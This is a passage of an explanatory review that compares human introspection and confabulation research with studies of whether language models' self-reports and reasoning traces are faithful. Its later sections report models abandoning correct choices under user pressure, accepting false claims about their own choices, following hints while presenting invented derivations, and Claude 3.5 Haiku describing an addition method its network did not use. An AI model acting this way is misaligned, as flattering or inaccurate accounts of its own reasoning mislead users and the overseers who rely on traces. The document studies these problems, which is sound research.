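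People who used a single feature could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. They made up about half of the people in the home studies but only 15% in the film study, and leaving them out lowers the correlations only a little. People could also score well by knowing which features they ignored. The third row of the table accounts for this, and there accuracy about homes remains good but accuracy about films becomes fairly modest.

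People were worse at reporting how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% reported the right method, well above the roughly 17% expected from guessing, but most people still got at least one shortcut wrong. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right. But they expected an average correlation of only .44 for the weights, and three of them predicted a figure as high as .80.

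### Does the person know more than an observer?

People might report accurately on their choices without introspecting. They could infer what they cared about from the choices themselves, or rely on shared theories, which Nisbett and Wilson thought would serve an observer just as well. In the remaining two studies, Morris and colleagues therefore showed each of 421 observers all 100 choices of one earlier participant and asked for that person's weights and method. They paid the observers for accuracy, but had not done so for the people making the choices.

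The observers did worse than the choosers, with average correlations of about .63 for homes (.17 lower) and .32 for films (.25 lower). The choosers' reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes as the observers' did, and five times as much for films. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method.

The choosers may still have relied on private knowledge about themselves rather than introspection. Someone who knows that she has always hated small homes could report a high weight for size without observing how she made these choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People with experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race did no better. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that neither check is decisive. A stronger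 test would alter people's weights in a way they could not foresee and measure whether their reports changed to match.

These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues randomly varied which home appeared on which side, so a preference for one side would only have added noise to the fitted weights, and the study could not have detected a failure to report that preference. People were good at reporting how much they had cared about features listed in a table, when they had been instructed to watch how they chose. Morris and colleagues note that influences may be harder to notice when nobody lists them.

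The results fit less well with Ericsson and Simon's objection to asking people to summarise many trials long after the early ones have left short-term memory. Here people had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so they had been choosing for more than eleven minutes before anyone asked them to summarise. Many probably settled on a policy early, such as taking the bigger home, and could keep it in mind throughout. If so, a report can be accurate even when it isn't concurrent.

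The accuracy of people's reports also varied widely, from worse than chance to nearly perfect. Morris and colleagues tried to predict who would be accurate from tests of attention and reasoning, and from questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had, but none of these worked.

### What words add to choices

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether people's words add information beyond what their choices reveal. They turned the weights inferred from people's choices into plain-language profiles and let people correct them. About 450 people did this for moral dilemmas and another 449 for films. Their corrections made the profiles better at predicting choices that had not been used to build them.

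Think-aloud records allow a similar check on a much larger scale. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, collected 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud about risky choices. A language model that used the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models or neural networks did. But the transcripts gave it an advantage, because a speaker may reveal the decision, for example by saying she would rather have the sure money.

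A similar caution applies to *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), in which a language model checked people's written accounts of choosing between lotteries for a set list of reasons. The reasons fitted the choices in 95% of trials, but they would fit just as well if people had chosen for no clear reason and justified the choice afterwards. The study's predictions of new choices are better evidence, and they were about as good as those of established models. The study also found that people's reasons depended more on the lotteries than on who was choosing. This is a problem for any method that assumes one set of weights fits a whole series of choices, although Morris and colleagues checked that assumption in their own data and found no strong violation.

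In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs that might explain how each of 72 people chose between gambles. The researchers gave the model some of the person's choices, either alone or with what the person had said while making them. They then tested the programs on ten further choices. The programs received only the gambles as input, so they could not get the answer from a person announcing a decision aloud.

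Programs written using the transcripts fitted the new choices better on average, and did so for about 60% of people. For 69% of people, the best program belonged to a different family. The family often changed from programs that calculate each gamble's value and subtract one from the other to programs that first transform and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. Both kinds can produce much the same choices, so choices alone may not be enough to tell them apart. The 69% is hard to interpret because the researchers do not report how often running the search twice on the same choices would change the family.

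Thinking aloud can reveal problem-solving steps that don't appear in the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The final equation shows only the steps that worked. The transcripts also contain abandoned attempts and subgoals such as "Can I make 12?", although people voiced a subgoal in only 9% of the trials. People usually tried more operations when they failed than when they succeeded.

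Coding all 4,947 usable trials by hand would have taken about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in under two hours for $74, and agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The model also saw the equation each person had entered, so its coding isn't an independent check on what people said. Another 1,240 trials were unusable because they contained no relevant speech, even though a voice detector prompted people who went quiet.

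### Models with known preferences

Researchers can only estimate how much weight a person gives each feature of a choice, but they can train a language model to use weights they have chosen. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five features, and the researchers drew each character's weight for each feature at random from –100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. During training, the models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

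The researchers then gave the models new pairs of options and estimated the weights they had learned from their choices. These correlated with the intended weights at .84 and .87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each feature. The reports correlated with the learned weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the models without the training, the correlations were .10 and –.01, so general knowledge about what people like in a condo doesn't explain the result.

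Training improved the reports. Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to .74 and .75. The models also got better at reporting preferences they had not been trained to have, such as which cereal they would pick for Jean Valjean. Those correlations rose from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. If this second finding holds, it is the more useful one, since developers mostly want to know about preferences they did not choose. But it is less certain, because these weights were not random, so a model could be right by making a sensible guess about Jean Valjean.

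Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' scores with the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. (Adam Morris worked on both studies.) The human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the model figure pools 500 features across all the characters, so the two are not quite the same measure. The people also hadn't practiced reporting their weights.

Researchers disagree more about how the models do it. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training may have stored a description of each character's tastes alongside the tendency to choose accordingly. The model would then be retrieving a fact about Macbeth, as a reader of the play could, rather than monitoring its own decision. Keeping the choices and the reports in separate conversations, as *Identifying Introspection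 From the Inside* (2026) also does, stops a model from inferring its weights from choices it has just made, but the model could have inferred them during training, when it saw 50 examples.

The original models are also a weaker comparison than Morris's observers, who saw every choice. A closer equivalent would be a second model that reads Macbeth's 50 choices and estimates his weights. Binder and colleagues came closer to this in an earlier experiment, in which they trained models to predict their own responses. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. But a model might succeed by silently working out its response and then describing it, which would not show why it responds that way.

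*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses more confidence that some introspection is involved. It cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which training could adjust only a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to a network's internal activity. The vector made the model favour risky options, and the model could still report this tendency, which makes it less likely that the report came from a separately stored description. However, a vector that makes risky options more attractive might also make the word "risk" more likely in anything the model writes.

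None of these experiments tested a reasoning trace. In Plunkett's study, the models had to answer each choice with only A or B, so there was no written reasoning to compare with the weights. The experiments show what a model can report about its preferences when asked directly, while hint tests show what it mentions without being asked. A model could do well at one and badly at the other, just as a shopper who can rank the features of a home for an interviewer may not mention any of them when thinking aloud while reading the listings.

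Plunkett and colleagues suggest adapting their method to traces. Researchers could give a reasoning model known weights for different features, have it reason before each choice, and measure how much the trace discusses each feature. If ceiling height strongly affected the choices but hardly appeared in the traces, researchers could measure how unfaithful the traces were without planting a hint.

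### Coding traces against outside criteria

Researchers in educational testing have a routine for using verbal reports without taking them at face value. They record students thinking aloud as they answer a test question, then code what the students say against a list of skills that experts expect the question to require. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) proposes treating models' written reasoning the same way, as "a claim to be examined against external criteria". A Q-matrix is a table showing which skills each question requires.

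Their questions were subtractions such as 4 4/12 – 2 7/12. The usual method is to borrow one from the 4, giving 3 16/12 – 2 7/12, then subtract the whole numbers and fractions separately to get 1 9/12, and simplify to 1 3/4. This uses four skills: borrowing, separating whole numbers from fractions, subtracting fractions and simplifying. The researchers asked four models to solve ten variants of this question and label each step with the skill it used.

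Three of the models got every answer right and labelled all four skills every time. GPT-4o mini got only five of the ten answers right, yet labelled all four skills on eight questions. On the other two, it carried out the missing operation inside a step it labelled as something else. It also worked in a different order from the others, subtracting first and borrowing only when it reached a negative fraction. On questions that needed fewer skills, at least 23 of each model's 24 judgments were correct. A model that always listed all four skills would have got 15 right, so these models were not just listing every skill regardless of the question.

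Zhang and colleagues then used 11 published questions for which experts had already drawn up a table of 44 entries. Tables built from the models' written steps matched the experts' table on 81% of entries on average. When the models filled in the table directly, without solving the questions, they matched it on 88%. The researchers closely examined four sets of traces, and in 29 of the 32 disagreements they found there, the experts had listed a skill that the model had not.

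Some of these omissions were correct, because the experts had classified questions by type, and the numbers in a particular question sometimes made a skill unnecessary. Two statistical checks against the answers of 536 students also suggested removing three entries from the experts' table. One table built from a model's steps fitted the students' answers as well as the experts' table did, although the two differed on eight entries. An outside criterion such as the experts' table can therefore be wrong too, so a mismatch is a reason to read the trace before concluding that it is wrong.

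This method can show that a trace contains the steps a problem needs, but not that the network used them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed text, not internal computation. Their traces also differ from unprompted ones because the model had to sort each step under a heading, which makes the trace what Ericsson and Simon would call a Level 3 report. Nobody independently checked the labels. Small changes to the labelling instructions altered the results, and so did rerunning the same model.

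### Accurate reports that cause nothing

In Plunkett's experiment, the report cannot have caused the choices, because the model wrote it in a different conversation. The learned weights affect both the choices and the report, so the two can agree perfectly even if the report has no influence on the choices. The same is true of Morris's participants, who reported their weights after they had finished choosing.

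The card sorters may be different, because they stated a rule before acting on it. A reasoning trace also comes before the answer, but agreement between the two does not show that the trace helped produce the answer. If the model had already reached an answer internally and wrote the trace to fit it, the two would almost certainly agree.

Someone who wants to know whether a model favours large condos needs only an accurate report, whatever produced it. But a developer who hopes to change the model's choices by correcting its written reasoning needs that reasoning to affect the choices. The argument that a model could not carry out a complicated plan without writing it down also depends on the reasoning having this effect. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the report and see whether the choice changes too.

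## Reasons given for choices that were never made

Psychologists have also run the opposite test, in which they secretly change the choice and see whether the reasons change with it. If a man explains why he chose a photograph he actually rejected, his explanation must be false. Experiments with planted causes can rarely show with such certainty that a particular person's explanation is false.

### The card trick

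In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, each with a card showing the other face hidden behind it. When the person pointed to one, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid one across the table. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter slid over the hidden card, so the person picked up the face they had rejected and explained the choice while looking at that face.

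Two people saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps among the others. People showed some sign of noticing 46 of these (13%) at the time. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, then described the trick and let anyone who had suspected it pick out the photographs that might have been swapped. The total detected was no more than 26%, even counting correct picks by people who also picked unswapped faces. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

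People explained the swapped choices much as they explained their real ones. The explanations were about equally long, and raters who did not know which were which found them equally detailed, emotional and confident. People were no more likely to be unable to give a reason after a swap. The one difference was that they questioned their own motives more often, though in only 5% of the explanations for swapped choices.

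Some reasons could apply only to the wrong face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said she liked the dark hair. Others could apply only to the face originally chosen, as when someone holding a photo of a solemn face mentioned a smile. Many, such as a remark about a nice face, could apply to either.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of these results, in which confabulation is normal and truthful reports are what need defending. The similarity between the two sets of explanations is weak support for that reading, since false explanations can resemble true ones without making the true ones suspect. Morris and colleagues compared people's reports with 100 of their actual choices and found that the reports were often accurate. The card trick does show that nobody can tell a true reason from a false one by how detailed or confident it sounds.

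### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). Participants objected to 27 of 160 swaps, or 17%, close to the original result. But when asked in a questionnaire whether they had noticed any problems, another 12 people described the swaps, bringing the number who reported them to 24 of the 32. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these late reports may have been guesses.

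The swaps also affected what people liked. Later in the same session, people rated each face separately. They rated the face they had chosen 0.91 standard deviations above the one they had rejected if they had explained their real choice, but only 0.38 above it if they had explained a swapped one. About two weeks later the two gaps were almost equal. Someone who defends a face she rejected may therefore have come to like it, and her reasons could be true of her new preference even though they are false about her earlier choice.

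Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, offer the strongest evidence that people hide what they notice. They showed people swapped pictures on a computer and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of 328 swaps straight away. Afterwards they identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps during the experiment, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen.

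The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women, as in most earlier studies. They reported 60% of the swaps at once, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. Their pupils widened even on swaps they never identified, so a wider pupil may not mean that the person consciously noticed anything. Some of the later identifications may also have been inferences, since people who see both pictures again can work out which one they would have chosen. And people can more easily believe that they pressed the wrong key on a computer than that they pointed at the wrong card.

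The detection rates don't measure how often people confabulated. Someone who notices the swap but makes up a reason to oblige the experimenter isn't being sincere, and so isn't confabulating. Johansson's 13% detection rate therefore doesn't show that people confabulated on the other 87% of swaps.

Deference to the experimenter also affects whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted 53 students with a fake computer error after the first swap. An actor then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent actor said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically reliable. In two further experiments,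 one with 442 people online, hints beforehand that the researchers were inexperienced or unprofessional had a similar, equally brief effect. The students had all seen the same faces for the same time, so the actor probably changed what they were willing to believe about the experiment, or to say, rather than what they remembered.

How people examine their choice also affects whether they notice a swap. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues had an expert interviewer guide people in describing some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. People apparently leave much of what they could recall unused when they are simply asked for their reasons.

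### Patients who explain what they could not know

In the clinical cases, brain damage prevents the speaker from accessing the relevant information. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and it receives visual information from the right of where a person is looking. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives visual information from the left. Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues could therefore show a patient a picture that reached the right hemisphere but not the hemisphere that controlled speech.

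*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known case. The patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. When asked to point to related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and, with his left, to a shovel, which went with the snow. The experimenter asked why, and he answered that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, could see the shovel but had not seen the snow scene. In another case, from *A little history goes a long way*, the experimenters showed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood, and said he had needed to stretch.

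People with some memory disorders invent things just as sincerely. In Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from a lack of vitamin B1 and often follows years of heavy drinking, a patient who has spent weeks in hospital may say that he was at work yesterday. In 1987 the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman found that patients' errors in recalling a story resembled those healthy people made after a much longer delay, which suggests that some confabulation is an ordinary response to a weak memory. Kopelman thought the elaborate stories that some patients tell unprompted had a different cause, involving damage to the frontal lobes.

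Cases like these show that a brain can produce a fluent and sincere explanation without the information needed to get it right, but not how often an undamaged brain does so. If the man's corpus callosum had been intact, it would have passed information about the snow to his speaking hemisphere, and he might simply have said that you clear snow with a shovel. Kopelman's comparison is better evidence about healthy people because he tested them as well.

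Researchers have also reassessed how completely the operation divides a patient. According to *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, the idea of a split consciousness came from early tests of vision and touch, where each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side. One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after his right hemisphere saw the word "Texas", and his comments showed no insight into why. But in 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report, aloud or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and roughly where. These patients still could not compare pictures on opposite sides. *A little history goes a long way* leaves open whether all such patients have two separate consciousnesses, or whether illness had reorganised some of their brains. The shovel story still holds if that patient's speaking hemisphere knew nothing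 of the snow, but researchers can't assume this of every patient who has had the operation.

### Swapped judgments in people and in models

Developers train chatbots partly on judgments by people, and increasingly by other models, about which of two responses is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether either kind of judge notices when its choice is swapped. In the human experiment, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed each worker the rejected response on the next page, labeled as the worker's selection, and asked for a justification. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

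Wu had language models sort the 200 justifications by which response they seemed to describe, then checked the results by hand.

| What the justification drew on | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The worker pointed out the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the worker had really chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response contained |
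| The swapped response | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Only the 21% are clear cases of people inventing reasons to fit the swap. One worker chose a response linking Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the worker praised the other response for the "specific and accurate information" that Lucifer was the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The workers who described their real choice must have remembered something of it. Nine people objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Many workers may also have had little preference to begin with, since their choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

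Wu tested fifteen models in conversation. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses, naming its choice and giving reasons, and the user then replied in one of three ways. In the misattribution condition, the user calmly congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger. In the social-pressure condition, the user named the model's real choice but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. In the control condition, the user named the real choice and applied no pressure, which let Wu separate the effect of the false statement from the effect of asking again.

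Nine models accepted the misattribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Social pressure was far more effective, with the median model giving up its choice in 91.4% of cases. That median covers thirteen models and excludes those for which a coding error mixed pressure with misattribution.

In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 accepted only one of 100 false statements about which response it had preferred. In that case, it had first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chosen B. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused, clear and relevant.

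Wu then repeated the test with the models' original reasons removed from the conversation, leaving only the choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of misattributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In the abstract, Wu describes a rise from near zero to over 50% as though it were general, but only four of the fifteen models accepted significantly more misattributions. Six still detected nearly all of them, and one model accepted fewer. Wu also reports that models accepted misattributions more often when their preference was weak, but counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, which doesn't measure the model's own uncertainty.

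These results provide almost no evidence about reasoning traces, because Wu removed the traces of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The experiment did not compare what such a model wrote before choosing with what it wrote after the false statement, and the model could not consult its trace in the second turn. In the printed example, the model writes "Choice: B" and then argues for B, so even the original reasons come after the choice, and the experiment compares two after-the-fact explanations.

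### Answers that carry the model's own name

A false statement from a user competes with the model's own earlier words, which also influence its answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked the model Gemma 3 12B questions such as which of two figures was a town's latitude. They then let it reconsider, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". It usually also received advice attributed to a second model that the researchers had invented.

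| How often Gemma changed its answer | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| When the advice contradicted its answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average when told the first answer came from another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

When Gemma was shown its own answer and given no advice, it never changed that answer. Its confidence also rose, although it had received no new information. The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model, which rules out a general tendency to repeat any visible answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible. All of these are older models.

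Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, similar to one that psychologists have found in people. The models may instead have learned it from conversations in which speakers mostly stand by what they have said. Either way, the bias depended on whether the model was told that the answer was its own, much as people in the card trick defended whatever the experimenter handed them as their choice.

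At the same time, Gemma gave too much weight to contrary advice. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify.

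### Memory, rereading and deference

A person in the card trick can check the photograph she is handed only against her memory, but a model's input in the second turn includes the whole conversation, including its choice of Response B. Forgetting therefore can't explain why it agrees that it chose A. It may be deferring to the user, or reading the message as a request to make the case for A. Under social pressure, most models abandoned their choice even though the user had stated it correctly, so a model can easily abandon a choice that is still recorded in its input.

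For the same reason, a model that corrects the user hasn't demonstrated self-knowledge, since anyone reading the conversation could make the same correction. Wu makes this point about the nine models that almost always objected, calling their behavior pattern matching. The point applies equally to the failures, which show that a model didn't use the record or didn't insist on it, but don't show that it lacked insight into its own preferences. Judging by Marchant's students, people may sometimes stay silent for similar social reasons.

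Kumaran and colleagues came closer to the card trick in a side experiment that falsified the record itself. The task was easy: deciding which of two numbers was even. They replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one and presented it as the model's own. The model switched away from it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown. About a quarter of the time, then, it kept a wrong answer it had never given, although some of the advice it received also favoured that answer. With the record changed, the model could detect the error only by working out the answer again. A person whose photograph has been swapped can ask herself which face she likes now, but she can also compare the photograph with what she remembers.

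### The parts of a trace that come after the decision

All of these people and models explained a choice after making it, usually because someone had asked them to. A model does the same when it responds to a user who asks how it reached an answer, or when it adds a justification to its answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so choice blindness is not direct evidence against traces in general. But a model can settle on an answer before it finishes writing the trace.

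Suppose that a model working on a multiple-choice question writes "it must be C" a third of the way through its trace, then spends the rest arguing against the other options. If nothing in that later text could change the answer, it only justifies a decision already made. A check also comes after a provisional answer, but it can change that answer. For example, a model that divides 765 by 45 to confirm that the result is 17 might find a mistake and start again. Readers can't always distinguish justification from checking by the wording, since a model can write "let me verify this" without verifying anything.

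Kumaran's results suggest that a model may become too confident in its own provisional answer once that answer appears in the trace, and its checks could then turn into justifications. This is an inference, because the experiments used short answers in separate turns and did not examine traces.

A model may also choose its answer before the trace begins. Some models follow a hint and then present an invented derivation as their own insight. If the hint had already determined the answer, the whole trace would be an explanation after the fact, even though it appears before the answer.

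Explanations given after the fact can be accurate, as Morris's participants showed, but they need separate evidence because they played no part in producing the answer. The first sentence that states an answer doesn't reliably show when the answer became fixed, so researchers have to stop the trace at different points and see whether the answer stays the same.

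## Editing the trace and looking inside the network

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a reasoning trace by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Psychologists can barely attempt this with people. They cannot delete the second half of a person's thoughts before asking for an answer, or insert a wrong number into someone's thoughts during multiplication. The card trick changes only what people believe they chose, after the choice. Measurements of brain activity are also too coarse to compare with a report sentence by sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes one of the closer attempts, a 2021 study of choice blindness by Rebouillat and colleagues that used a brain–computer interface. In that study, false feedback about a choice influenced people's reports more when the internal evidence for the choice was weak.

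Researchers can rewrite any word of a language model's trace and run the network again from that point. They can also record every number the network computes, though they often don't know what the numbers mean.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short, inserted mistakes and reworded the text, then had the model answer from the edited version. Researchers still use these edits. The effect on the answers varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models relied on their traces less. The models they tested, like those in Turpin's experiments, predate the training that reasoning models now receive.

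If *x* is the question and the trace has steps *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the model normally draws its answer *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ). Cutting the trace after step *k* replaces this with *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ). The other edits change the content or wording of part of the trace, and either keep the later steps or let the model write new ones.

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
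|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for the answer | The missing text probably didn't decide the answer, but the earlier text may have | The model needed the rest, or the sudden question disrupted it |
| Insert an error | The model ignored the error or corrected it | The model used the false step |
| Reword the trace but keep its meaning | The answer didn't depend on the exact wording | Style affects the reasoning, or the rewording lost something |

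If researchers delete a step from a trace and the model's answer stays the same, that is weak evidence that the step did nothing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace explaining that √144 is 12. With the step "144 = 12 × 12" deleted, the model still answered 12. But networks often have several routes to the same result, and when researchers block one, another can take over. The model may still have used the deleted step when it was present.

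A changed answer can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. The answer might then change because the text is strange, not because the deleted step mattered.

### Models that correct the edit

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that reasoning models often detect inserted errors. They took mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine of their openly available models could solve. They interrupted each trace at one of five points, changed it in one of seven ways, and had the same model continue it eight times. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer. The models recovered from most edits, including wrong steps and invented facts, though early edits did more harm than late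 ones.

In one problem, the solver must find a two-digit number *N* such that writing a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times *N*. So 500 + *N* = 9*N* – 12, and *N* is 64. The researchers inserted into one model's trace the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model continued "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem. Its final answer would have been the same if it had ignored the false claim, but it rejected the claim in writing, so a reader could follow the correction.

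Other corrections leave no sign in the text. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct length, 13, without comment. Some tests try to separate written corrections from silent ones. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often answer correctly after a corrupted trace. One version of its test ends the trace immediately after the error, so the model cannot correct it in writing. Another version hides the question, leaving the model only the corrupted trace to work from.

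Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording, seemingly the most harmless edit, lowered accuracy the most consistently. A second model rewrote each trace up to the interruption in a more assertive style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in untouched traces, compared with 7% to 8% in the reworded text and in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces after the rewording.

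The researchers concluded that expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" help models recover. They tested this on the logic problems by adding "Wait" after each edit. When the edit inserted the opening of an unrelated problem early in the trace, adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points. When the edit only reworded the trace, it raised the rate by at most 3 points, so the lack of expressed doubt may explain only part of the harm.

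These models may also have barely needed the text they were given. Even the smallest model could solve every problem, and a larger model could have started again. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ recovered 97% of the time when it continued an edited trace from the smallest model, while the smallest model recovered 67% of the time when it continued one from QwQ. Recovery therefore depended mostly on which model continued the trace, not on which model wrote it.

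### Right answers after invalid traces

A trace can affect an answer without being a correct derivation of it. It is hard to check whether a derivation in ordinary prose is correct, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used artificial school mathematics that a program can check step by step.

In one of their problems, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut), and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. All arithmetic wraps round at 23, as on a 23-hour clock. There are 21 manatees, each with 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. Multiplying 21 by 16 gives 336, which becomes 14, the answer.

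The researchers trained very small networks from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, always with valid traces, and then tested the networks on longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% of them |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% of them |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% of them |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces looked fine on their own. A reader could find the mistake, usually a step that used the wrong quantity, only by comparing the trace with the problem.

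Some of the mistakes were probably harmless. The program would reject a trace that used the number of manatees in place of the number of salivary glands, although both are 21. Some of the right answers were luck, since always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. At 23 operations, the network got 1,720 of 4,096 problems wrong, and 750 of its correct answers had invalid traces. If all the wrong answers had invalid traces, about 30% of invalid traces still led to the right answer. That is twice the 15% rate, so luck could explain perhaps half of those right answers.

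Puduppully and colleagues also trained networks on damaged traces. One network learned from traces that belonged to other problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems within the range it had trained on, compared with 88% for a network trained to answer without a trace, so the mismatched traces didn't help. Another learned from traces with scrambled opening sentences, which made up about a fifth of the text. At 23 operations it scored 60%, as good as the network trained on intact traces and far better than the 18% for no trace, though the program rejected every trace it wrote. This doesn't mean that gibberish works as well as reasoning, because most of each trace was still readable, and a network trained on completely scrambled traces scored 1%.

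An invalid trace can still be faithful, just as a student who makes a mistake and writes it down leaves an accurate record of faulty reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and their networks are tiny compared with commercial models. Their result still undermines the common assumption that a correct answer indicates valid reasoning in the trace, especially on problems harder than those in training.

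### How a model added 36 and 59

Looking inside the network can reveal a process that the text leaves out. To do this, researchers at Anthropic trained a substitute network to imitate the original using features, which are components that people can interpret more easily. They then drew attribution graphs, which show which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to an answer. A graph is only a hypothesis until the researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a simple case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

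The researchers also traced how the same model added 36 and 59. One path worked with approximate sizes and put the sum near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. When they asked the model how it had got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

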